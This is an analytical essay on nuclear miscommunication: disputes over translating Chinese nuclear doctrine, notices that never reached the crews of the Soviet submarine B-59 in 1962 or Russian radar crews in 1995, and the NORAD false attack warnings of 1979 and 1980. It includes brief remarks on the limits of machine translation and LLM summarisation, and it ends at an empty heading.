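The dispute over China's nuclear texts concerns its declaration, made on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances". American officials have long doubted this, partly because of a classified Chinese textbook from 2004, *The Science of Operations of the Second Artillery*. The Second Artillery, now called the Rocket Force, ran China's land-based nuclear missiles. Kulacki reports in *Chickens Talking With Ducks* that he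 studied the Chinese text at length and found that it reflects the declared policy throughout its 409 pages, describing a small force that is kept off alert and is for use only in retaliation.

The passage that worries Americans describes a war in which the United States is bombing major Chinese targets with conventional weapons and China has no good way to resist. The targets might include nuclear or hydroelectric power stations, or large cities such as Beijing. China could then "lower" its nuclear threshold. Some analysts concluded that China might fire first, and a news agency reported in January 2011 that China was shifting its rules. Kulacki argued in The Diplomat in 2020 that the passage refers to the threshold for threatening to use nuclear weapons. China would put its forces on alert and perhaps announce its intended targets. The next chapter opens by stating that the missile forces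 will attack only after an enemy has carried out a nuclear attack on China.

The Chinese terms *weishe* and *ezhi* add to the confusion. Chinese diplomats and civilian experts, who took their vocabulary from foreign arms control specialists, use *weishe* for "deterrence". According to Kulacki, the Second Artillery used *ezhi* for deterrence and *weishe* for "coercion", meaning the use of threats to make an enemy stop what it is doing. If a translator always renders *weishe* as "deterrence", readers will misunderstand the missile officers, while "coercion" would make the diplomats sound aggressive. Kulacki's own 2020 article gives the title of the disputed chapter as "Second Artillery Deterrence Operations" and then quotes a passage about "nuclear coercion", so a reader of the English cannot tell whether the Chinese word changed.

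These doubts affected diplomacy. Kulacki wrote that after more than a decade of talks, the United States and China had not got past the first item on their agenda, their declared policies on nuclear use. Chinese participants told him in 2011 that the Obama administration had turned down official talks led by the Foreign Ministry and insisted on meeting officers of the Second Artillery, whom it expected to speak with more authority. On his reading of the textbook, those officers would have described the same policy in different words.

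The word "strategic" causes similar trouble. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership published a decision to "accelerate the development of strategic deterrent capabilities". Someone who heard the sentence quoted at an American panel took it to refer to nuclear weapons. Kulacki (2024), in *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy*, calls this highly unlikely. He explains that Americans often use "strategic" as a polite word for "nuclear", while Chinese military writers use it for anything that could decide a conflict, including conventional missiles, cyber weapons and artificial intelligence. He cites a professor at a Chinese military university who explained the phrase by describing the American equivalent. However, the professor's list starts with nuclear forces and also includes missile defences and antisatellite weapons. The phrase therefore probably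 covers nuclear weapons among other capabilities, so the American listener was only partly wrong.

### The case for distrusting the pledge

Some analysts' arguments for doubting China's promise still hold when the texts are translated better. Alastair Iain Johnston argued in the mid-1990s that Chinese military writers favoured "limited deterrence", which in the American definition means preparing to strike an enemy's forces and win a nuclear war, if necessary by striking first. Michael Chase, Andrew Erickson and Christopher Yeaw made a similar argument in 2009. The alternative, "minimal deterrence", requires only enough surviving weapons to punish an attacker's cities, leaders or industry. Others thought that if officers and diplomats used different vocabularies, China might have one policy for show and another for war. Kulacki answers that the two groups had developed their terms separately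 and rarely spoke to each other.

The Soviet Union's no-first-use pledge also left American officials with little trust in such promises. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that he "could drive a truck" through the holes in the Chinese policy, because in some situations China might decide that first use had already occurred when the United States would say it had not. A conventional attack on Chinese nuclear missiles is an obvious candidate. When a senator pressed him, Richard called the policy "very opaque" and said he was relying on very little information.

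The textbook is not a full answer to Richard. It is explicit about what missile crews may do, and Kulacki's reading is stronger on that point. But it leaves nuclear policy to China's top leaders, who could change their minds in a war regardless of the textbook.

The force that the textbook described has changed as well. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 four years later. In 2021 independent researchers used satellite images to find three new missile fields with about 300 silos in total. The Pentagon also says that China is moving part of its force towards launch on warning. Of the three features that Kulacki found in the text, the small force is disappearing and the low alert may be too. Neither change shows that China would fire first, since a government that fears a disarming strike has reason to build more missiles and keep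 them ready even if it plans only to retaliate. But even an accurate translation of a 2004 text is now weak evidence about present policy.

Kulacki himself was alarmed by one idea in the disputed chapter, that alerting the missiles would shock the United States into halting its bombing. He thinks an American president might instead try to destroy the missiles before China could launch them, especially after hearing from Strategic Command that China was preparing to strike first. An accurate reading of the alert would reduce that danger but not remove it, because from outside, crews preparing to retaliate look much like crews preparing to attack.

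### The same words, different definitions

A translation can be correct word for word and still mislead if the two sides define the term differently. According to a note to *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, the Pentagon's definition of "launch under attack" is exactly equivalent to that policy. Russian military experts commonly take the phrase to mean retaliation after a strike has been delivered and nuclear explosions have been confirmed. The note cites Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile officer who wrote about both countries' command systems.

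The disagreement is over when an attack begins. The Pentagon considers a country under attack once enemy missiles are in the air, while in Russian usage it is under attack once they have exploded. An intercontinental missile can take up to half an hour to reach its target, and by then it would be clear if the warning was false.

If an American official tells a Russian counterpart that the United States keeps the option to launch under attack, the interpreter can translate every word correctly and still mislead the listener. The Russian may be reassured that Washington would wait for proof, when the official meant that missiles could leave within minutes of a radar report. Conversely, an American who reads a Russian article in favour of launching "under attack" may take it as support for a quick launch when it was meant as an argument for restraint. Neither has any reason to look the phrase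 up, because it makes sense in both languages.

China's pledge has the same gap. If China adopts launch on warning, it could fire at a country whose missiles are in flight but have not yet exploded, and say that the other side had used nuclear weapons first. If the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing that it had kept its pledge.

### Glossaries and their limits

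Governments and scientists have tried to deal with mismatched terms by agreeing on glossaries. In 2006 American and Chinese arms control experts began work on an English–Chinese glossary, which the US National Academies published in 2008. They took 18 months to agree on about 1,000 terms and could not agree on several important ones, above all "limited deterrence". A member of the American team had found the phrase in Chinese military texts and based an interpretation of Chinese policy on it. The Chinese experts replied that those texts were not authoritative and that the American definition did not describe China's policy. Because this disagreement was about China's policy, agreeing on a Chinese translation of the phrase would not have resolved it.

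The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) published a joint glossary in 2015, in English, French, Russian and Chinese. China led the work. The glossary gives diplomats a common starting point and shows them where they differ, but it leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Experts whom Chatham House interviewed thought that India and Pakistan should develop their own vocabulary for nuclear risk, because Western terms do not fit their languages or habits of speech. They said that metaphor, hyperbole and bluff are more common in some cultures than in others. Chatham House suggests that a cross-border working group could start by writing a regional glossary, which might also build some trust.

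A glossary can only record the usage of the people who negotiate it. The 2008 glossary gives *weishe* as the word for deterrence, which matches the usage of the civilian experts who wrote it. The Second Artillery's textbook dates from two years before work on the glossary began, and those experts had no part in choosing its terms. An analyst who used the glossary to translate the textbook would therefore have mistranslated one of its central words.

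### When machines translate such texts in bulk

In 2006 Kulacki complained, in part, that American analysts read too little. Many of them did not know Chinese well, and their public reports relied on a few sources, often newspapers. A digital archive of Chinese publications already held more than ten million items, and a search for "antisatellite" returned over 1,500 articles. One year, the Pentagon told Congress that it had identified no specific Chinese programme for antisatellite lasers. That year the archive held 50 articles containing both "antisatellite" and "laser", and at least one gave technical detail on China's own work. Machine translation would substantially help analysts without Chinese by letting them search and skim all of this. A modern program would probably also translate "arms control" correctly, because it is a standard term.

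The same scale also creates risks. Chatham House warns that overreliance on machine translation could lead to substantial misinterpretation unless governments also employ people who know the language and the culture. It gives no error rates, so the warning is an expert judgement, but the cases above suggest some ways such misinterpretation could happen.

Human translators tend to disagree, which is useful. The State Department's editors noticed that Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, had apparently seen a version of Suzuki's answer with the phrase "unworthy of public notice" where the monitors had "ignore it entirely". Anyone who compared the two would know that the Japanese word needed a closer look. A single program that translates a thousand manuals may make the same choice in nearly all of them. An analyst who then finds "deterrence" in 900 manuals may count 900 pieces of evidence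 about Chinese thinking, when much of that evidence is one decision about how to translate *weishe*. Loading an official glossary into the program would make its translations more consistent, but the chosen word could still be wrong for some authors.

Bulk translation also makes it hard to tell who wrote a text. In 2001 an American commission on space security quoted a junior officer's opinion essay as if it were a report from China's state news agency. The essay had appeared in a magazine that the agency owned, and the officer had taken his list of American weaknesses from American reports. The Pentagon twice told Congress about a Chinese "parasite satellite" that could attach itself to other satellites and destroy them. Kulacki traced the story to the website of a self-described military enthusiast in a small town. Hong Kong newspapers had copied his text, and US government translators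 translated their articles for the intelligence agencies. The enthusiast later cited American concern as proof that he had been right.

People made those mistakes while working with a few documents at a time. A program that translates everything turns the enthusiast's page, the newspaper copies and a Party decision into equally fluent English, and an LLM summarising the results could report the copies as several sources that agree. Someone who reads Chinese can check a doubtful sentence, as Kulacki did with *ying*, but must first notice it among thousands that look equally sound. For *weishe*, the sentence alone may not be enough, because the right English word depends on whether a diplomat or a missile officer wrote it. The program can account for that only if someone has kept the author's name and post with the text.

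## Notices that did not reach the crews: Cuba in 1962 and Norway in 1995

Accurate translation can help only if the message arrives. In October 1962 and January 1995, a government explained in advance an act that could look like an attack, but the explanation apparently never reached the people who had to interpret the act. The first case involved American warships and Soviet submarines near Cuba, and the second involved a Norwegian research rocket and Russian radar crews.

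### The signal to surface

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine to stop Soviet weapons from reaching Cuba. The US Navy knew that Soviet submarines were in the Atlantic and wanted a way to make them surface and identify themselves. The next day, naval officers told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that practice depth charges would be the best signal. These were about the size of a hand grenade, and McNamara said they could hit a submarine without damaging it.

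The State Department cabled the procedure to Moscow overnight. According to *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962), American forces would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a coded sonar signal meaning "rise to surface". A submarine that heard them should surface on an easterly course. Washington also sent the text to other governments and published it as a notice to mariners.

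The notice had to pass from McNamara through the State Department, the American embassy in Moscow and the Soviet foreign ministry to naval headquarters, which would then have to radio it to the submarines. Kennedy's advisers discussed the weak points on the morning of 24 October, according to a transcript from the National Security Archive. Alexis Johnson, the State Department official who had sent the cable, told the meeting that Moscow had not acknowledged it. He thought the signals added to a standard practice that the Soviets accepted, but McNamara explained that the procedure was new and that he had asked for it only the day before.

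McNamara also doubted that Soviet crews could interpret the sonar signal, which left the depth charge as "the warning notice and the instruction to surface". Crew members would understand an explosion as a signal to surface only if they had read the notice describing the procedure. In a partly inaudible exchange, McNamara and Johnson, the two men most responsible for that notice, seem to have doubted that it had had time to get from Moscow to the submarine.

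### On board B-59

Four Soviet submarines had left their base near Murmansk on 1 October, bound for Cuba. The Americans did not know that each carried a nuclear torpedo roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It is unclear what authority the captains had to use it. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that they had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed their submarine. But *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that a security officer on one of the four, B-130, told the captain that the crew could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters.

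American destroyers caught up with another of the four, B-59, on 27 October. According to a chronology compiled by the National Security Archive, USS Beale signalled with practice depth charges and sonar at 4:59 p.m. and got no response. USS Cony dropped five hand grenades half an hour later. The announced signal was five explosions, but a crew that had not received the notice had no reason to count them. The submarines had also been hearing explosions for days, and not all were signals. American forces were using buoys that set off small charges and located submarines from the echoes.

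Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In a talk in Moscow, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), he described temperatures of 50°C inside the submarines and 60 to 65°C in the diesel compartments and sonar cabins, along with foul air and too little drinking water. Sailors fainted and then went back to work. Communications with headquarters were unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. They knew the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been close to war.

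The best-known account of what happened next comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59. Orlov said that as the charges exploded, Captain Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to contact Moscow, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted "We're going to blast them now!" Arkhipov calmed him, and they decided to surface. Burr and Blanton call Orlov's description of the order controversial and report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it.

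The National Security Archive (2022) places the critical moment later, after low batteries had forced B-59 to the surface at about 8:50 p.m. Savitsky and Arkhipov climbed to the conning tower, and American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above them, shone powerful searchlights and fired cannon. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

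How much the notice could have helped depends on which version is correct. If the charges provoked Savitsky, a crew that knew the procedure might have recognised them as a signal. If searchlights and gunfire provoked him, the notice would have helped much less, because it covered only explosive and sonar signals to a submerged submarine.

None of the men who reported Savitsky's order saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov saw it, but in his talk he left out his own part and did not discuss the nuclear torpedo. By Arkhipov's account, the searchlights blinded and shocked Savitsky so badly that he could not give orders, and once he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov imagined a worse outcome, in which the captain dived by instinct and nobody below asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at them. He was presenting an official version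 and was angry that the press had revealed the incident, so his silence is poor evidence that Savitsky gave no order. Savitsky probably believed for a short time that he was under attack, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The evidence does not support versions in which Arkhipov stopped a torpedo that was ready to fire.

Sources disagree on whether the notice reached the submarines. Soviet commanders told interviewers that they never received it, which would mean it stopped somewhere between the foreign ministry in Moscow and the submarines' radios. B-59's captain, Savitsky, was probably not among those interviewed, since he had died by 1997. The chronology also cites *October Fury*, a book by the retired US Navy officer Peter Huchthausen, for the claim that headquarters passed the procedure to the submarines on 25 October. If so, B-59's crew knew about the practice charges but did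 not connect the notice with the explosions they heard, and at first thought they were under attack. The commanders' testimony is more direct than Huchthausen's account, though it came decades later.

### The rocket from Andøya

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry sent a note to the foreign embassies in Oslo announcing three research rocket launches from the Andøya range. The launches could take place on any morning between 15 January and 10 February, depending on scientific conditions. One rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, would study the northern lights. The ministry added that it needed no reply.

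The note should have gone from the Russian embassy through the ministries in Moscow to the early-warning command and then to the radar crews. Nobody has shown publicly where it stopped. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reported four years later that the information had got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and apparently never reached the missile force's command centre. The Nuclear Museum thinks it never reached Russian officials, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. Or someone may have registered the note without noticing that this rocket was unusual. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, but the Black Brant XII was much bigger than the earlier ones and about the size of a Trident II, the American submarine-launched nuclear missile.

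The rocket went up on 25 January 1995. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) reports that officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile whose altitude and range matched a Trident's. In Frontline's *Bruce Blair*, a former American missile launch officer explains that Trident submarines sometimes patrolled nearby, so the Russian military took any unidentified launch from those waters seriously. Computers also classified the rocket as a combat missile.

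Wright (2015) explains in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that the single missile was worrying because its trajectory suggested the United States might be about to explode a warhead high in the atmosphere. Russian planners feared that such an explosion would blind their radars just before a much larger attack.

### How far the alarm rose

Two days later the Financial Times quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, and had tracked the rocket with his defence minister and generals "from beginning to end". The suitcase links the president to his nuclear commanders. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reprints the quotation alongside other Western and Russian accounts. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system activated automatically up to the suitcase and returned to normal within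 minutes. The alert reportedly did not reach the launch teams at missile bases.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, though officials had never disclosed the details. By 2020 he considered it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin, and found it plausible that officials had staged the suitcase scene for him the next day. They had possible motives, since the war in Chechnya had hurt Russia's military reputation, and the services that ran the warning system were trying to keep the missile forces from taking over parts of it.

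Analysts disagree even more about how dangerous the incident was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American writer on nuclear policy, believed that senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, extrapolated from the episode to a minute-by-minute "timeline for a catastrophe". But Vladimir Dvorkin, who then headed a Russian defence ministry research institute, saw no danger, and Podvig rated the danger three out of ten.

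Much of this disagreement is about what Russia would have done if the alarm had lasted. Podvig argues that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If he is right, even a successful attempt to blind the radars would not have forced Yeltsin to decide within minutes. An officer from the warning station told a Russian newspaper in 1997 that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and that no extraordinary action was needed. Russian officers had reason to play down a mistake, but Cirincione offers his claim about the advice to launch only as a belief. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for a false warning that ended quickly than for a near launch.

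Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) argues instead that the same alarm during a political crisis might have led to a launch. Nobody can test that claim, and Podvig's point about waiting for explosions counts against it. But relations between Russia and the West were good in January 1995, which gave officers more reason to look for a harmless explanation.

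### What automation could have repaired

Translation does not seem to have caused the problem in either case. There is no sign that anyone in Moscow misread the wording of a notice, and translators had three days before the charges exploded around B-59 and five weeks before the Norwegian launch.

Automated routing might well have got Norway's 1995 notice to the crews. A program could extract the place and dates from every launch notice and show them to the warning centre whenever a radar track began at that place on one of those days. This would require only a standard form and a database, not AI. In January 1999 Norway announced another research rocket, and the Jamestown Foundation reported that Russian forces detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat. Officials may have fixed the channel for passing on notices, or the operators may have remembered 1995.

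A program that ranks messages by importance could have lost the note again. If hundreds of earlier launches had caused no alarm, a model trained on which notices had mattered in the past could, on sound statistical grounds, rank this one near the bottom. That ranking would suit a diplomat, but the radar crew needed the note because it was the only message that explained what they were seeing. A designer could make the program weigh the harm of missing a notice as well as how rarely one matters. Sending a page to the warning centre takes little effort, although staff who receive every such page may stop reading them.

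Even if the note arrived, a summary could leave out the useful part. The Norwegian ministry did not mention that the rocket was larger than usual, but the coordinates it gave were a clue. They put the fall of the fourth stage beyond 85 degrees north, roughly 1,800 kilometres from the range. An LLM asked to summarise the note in two lines for an official might write only that Norway planned three research launches in January and February. That would be accurate, but it would not prepare anyone for a rocket that looked like a Trident.

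Software could have done less for B-59, because the submarine's link with headquarters was unreliable. Chatham House notes that submerged submarines depend on low-frequency radio, and expects this to make incidents harder to interpret as India and Pakistan send nuclear weapons to sea. A program could have repeated the notice until the captain acknowledged it, but a reply might have revealed his position. The US Navy could not read the short coded transmissions between the submarines and their headquarters, but its listening posts could locate their source.

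Automatic receipts could also give false reassurance, because a system might mark a notice as delivered once it reached a foreign ministry, even if nobody had passed it on to a ship or radar station. Johnson at least knew that he had no acknowledgement, while the Norwegians had told the embassies that no reply was needed. Chatham House advises governments to assume that miscommunication will happen in a crisis and to build ways to detect it. In both cases, only a receipt from the crew would have shown that the notice had reached them.

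A notice is also only a claim by the other side. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that hours after the 1995 alarm had proved false, Russian defence sources were still saying it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch had been a test of Russia's warning radar. An attacker could announce a research flight to disguise a real missile. A program that cancelled an alarm whenever a track matched a notice could therefore dismiss a real attack, so the crew would still have to watch where the rocket was going, as the Russian officers did in 1995.

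## False attack warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

In the best-documented American false warnings, computers at NORAD's warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed attacks that no sensor had detected. The false data came from a test scenario in November 1979 and from a failed electronic component in June 1980. In the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, by contrast, Russian crews had to interpret a real object.

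### Two views of an attack

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 incidents. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the warning satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore see a submarine attack on two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers. SAC received only NORAD's analysis of data from the other radars.

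In 1979, duty officers at the four posts held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences", the lowest level of warning call, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

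Two of the four threat assessment conferences held between October 1979 and June 1980 concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call at 4 a.m. Odom (1979) recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip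 of Oregon.

### The test attack of November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was testing software for a new computer system, the 427M, on the computers that handled live warnings. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. On 9 November a simulated Soviet missile attack passed from a test onto the live warning display.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the software was testing the 427M when the scenario "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". In a March 1980 letter held by the Archive, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

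The system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts, as designed. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the warning looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not look like a local glitch because it appeared on screens in several places. But all those screens were showing the output of NORAD's computers, so their agreement was no evidence of an attack.

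Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described how the warning was found to be false in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensors did not support the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on their way. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no strategic attack was under way.

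By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, but without the president or the defence secretary on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable. He had reason to reassure the president, but he gave his account within two weeks of the event and was specific on this point.

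The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm and wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington answered that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He also told colleagues that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

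### False missile counts in June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer put the messages together after the main computers had finished their analysis. In June 1980 a 46-cent integrated circuit in the multiplexer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors appeared in different fields and in messages to different command posts.

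At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, where officers saw no evidence of a launch. They could not see the false numbers, because NORAD had no display of the messages it sent. SAC's controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required on any sign of attack. When the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. The display then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

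The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference. The command posts soon agreed that the data were wrong, and he called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The president's emergency aircraft had also taxied into position, according to a White House fact sheet held by the National Security Archive, but the senior watch officer told its crew to stay there.

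Officers later gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the warning:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were receiving very different numbers.

The second and third clues appeared only because the component failed at random. In November 1979, the false data had looked like a coherent attack and had appeared at several posts at once. Comparing the display with the sensor data was the check that worked both times.

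NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the false counts returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference. Engineers identified the circuit as the cause but could not make it fail again in later tests, a result Carter marked with an exclamation mark in Brown's report.

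In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, attributed the June failure to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. This diagnosis is more useful than blaming the circuit, because components will always fail sometimes, but a better design would have kept one failed component from producing an attack warning.

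A well-known story about Brzezinski may belong to either incident. Robert Gates, a former White House official, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 in its 2012 account, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and a later National Security Archive posting quotes Odom saying that he had monitored that night's conference. But Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, so he may have combined the two incidents.

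### How close the warnings came to causing harm

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. They thought that starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution and that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. In 1985, however, GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

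The senators' claim is well supported for those particular nights, because officers doubted the data within minutes and never called a missile attack conference. It is less well supported for the system in general. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same fault could have been more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. During a test, the sensors would have shown real launches alongside the false ones. Journalists also asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American precautions and raised their own alert. A US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

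Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed some stray data.

### What NORAD changed

After the November 1979 false warning, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination. NORAD then built a separate test facility for $16 million. After the June 1980 false warnings, NORAD removed the missile counts from the line-check messages and added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it. It also installed a display of the messages it was sending to the other posts and required its commander to release every warning. At SAC, the duty officer was to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data in most conditions before sending crews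 to their aircraft. While the investigation continued, a secure telephone link between the command centres let officers override a false computer warning by voice.

These were good repairs for the two known faults, but Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the 1985 testimony, reports that false events had not stopped. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of work, no phase of five programmes to modernise the system was in operation.

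### The later American procedure

The best public guide to current practice is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, though a newer version may have replaced it. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, obtained a partly redacted copy and summarises it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026).

The instruction divides warning into detecting an event, assessing whether it is a threat, and notifying the command centres. It states that adjusting the system can change the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate them. For an attack on North America, it relies on satellites and radar to confirm each other. The system sends each report over a fast line and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software deletes the second copy so that the warning centre does not process the same report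 twice.

The policy is different for warnings of shorter-range missiles in a region such as the Middle East. Those missiles arrive so quickly that commanders accept more false reports in order to get warnings sooner. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a report. If the report turns out to be false, the unit must immediately send a cancellation and explain it on a voice conference. If a technical fault keeps producing false reports, the unit can switch off its transmission system until someone fixes the fault.

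In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action. This saves seconds, but it removes protection against accidental reports when they could do the most harm. Hayes also points out that regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect both. He thinks the instruction's repeated demand for "unambiguous" information is unrealistic. The instruction's own rules for cancelling reports support his view, since they would be unnecessary if the information were always clear.

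### Illustration: what a second sensor adds

Some invented figures show why the comparison with other sensors matters so much. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. The first sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives one false warning per 100,000 hours. Ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years, would then contain on average one attack and about 100 false warnings. The chance that a given warning is real is

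0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

The sensor is very good, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its warnings are false. Now add a second, independent sensor that also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms only 0.1% of the first sensor's false warnings. It would confirm 0.98 of the expected real warnings and 0.1 of the 100 false ones. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is

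0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.1) ≈ 91%.

This calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so whatever fooled the first sensor does not make the second more likely to be wrong. If both sensors send their data through the same processor and the processor causes the false warnings, the second will confirm every one of them, and the chance of a real attack stays at about 1%. The table shows that even a small shared fault makes confirmation much weaker evidence of an attack, assuming the second sensor always confirms a false warning from the shared processor.

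| Share of false warnings that come from the shared processor | Chance of a real attack when both sensors report one |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

The result also depends on how likely officers thought an attack was before the warning. If officers in a crisis thought an attack was a thousand times more likely, at 1 in 10,000 per hour, the first sensor's warning alone would raise their estimate to about 91%. Fear would have the same effect on the calculation as a second independent sensor. An officer with only a satellite alarm, like Stanislav Petrov in the Soviet Union in 1983, must therefore rely heavily on a judgement about how likely an attack was before the alarm.

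Nobody knows the true figures. One false warning per 100,000 hours is about one every 11 years, but NORAD had its November and June incidents within seven months. For less serious events, *Let's go No-LOW* cites a far higher count of 20,784 false indications of missile attack between 1977 and 1984, more than 5% of which needed further review.

### One AI model reading several sensors

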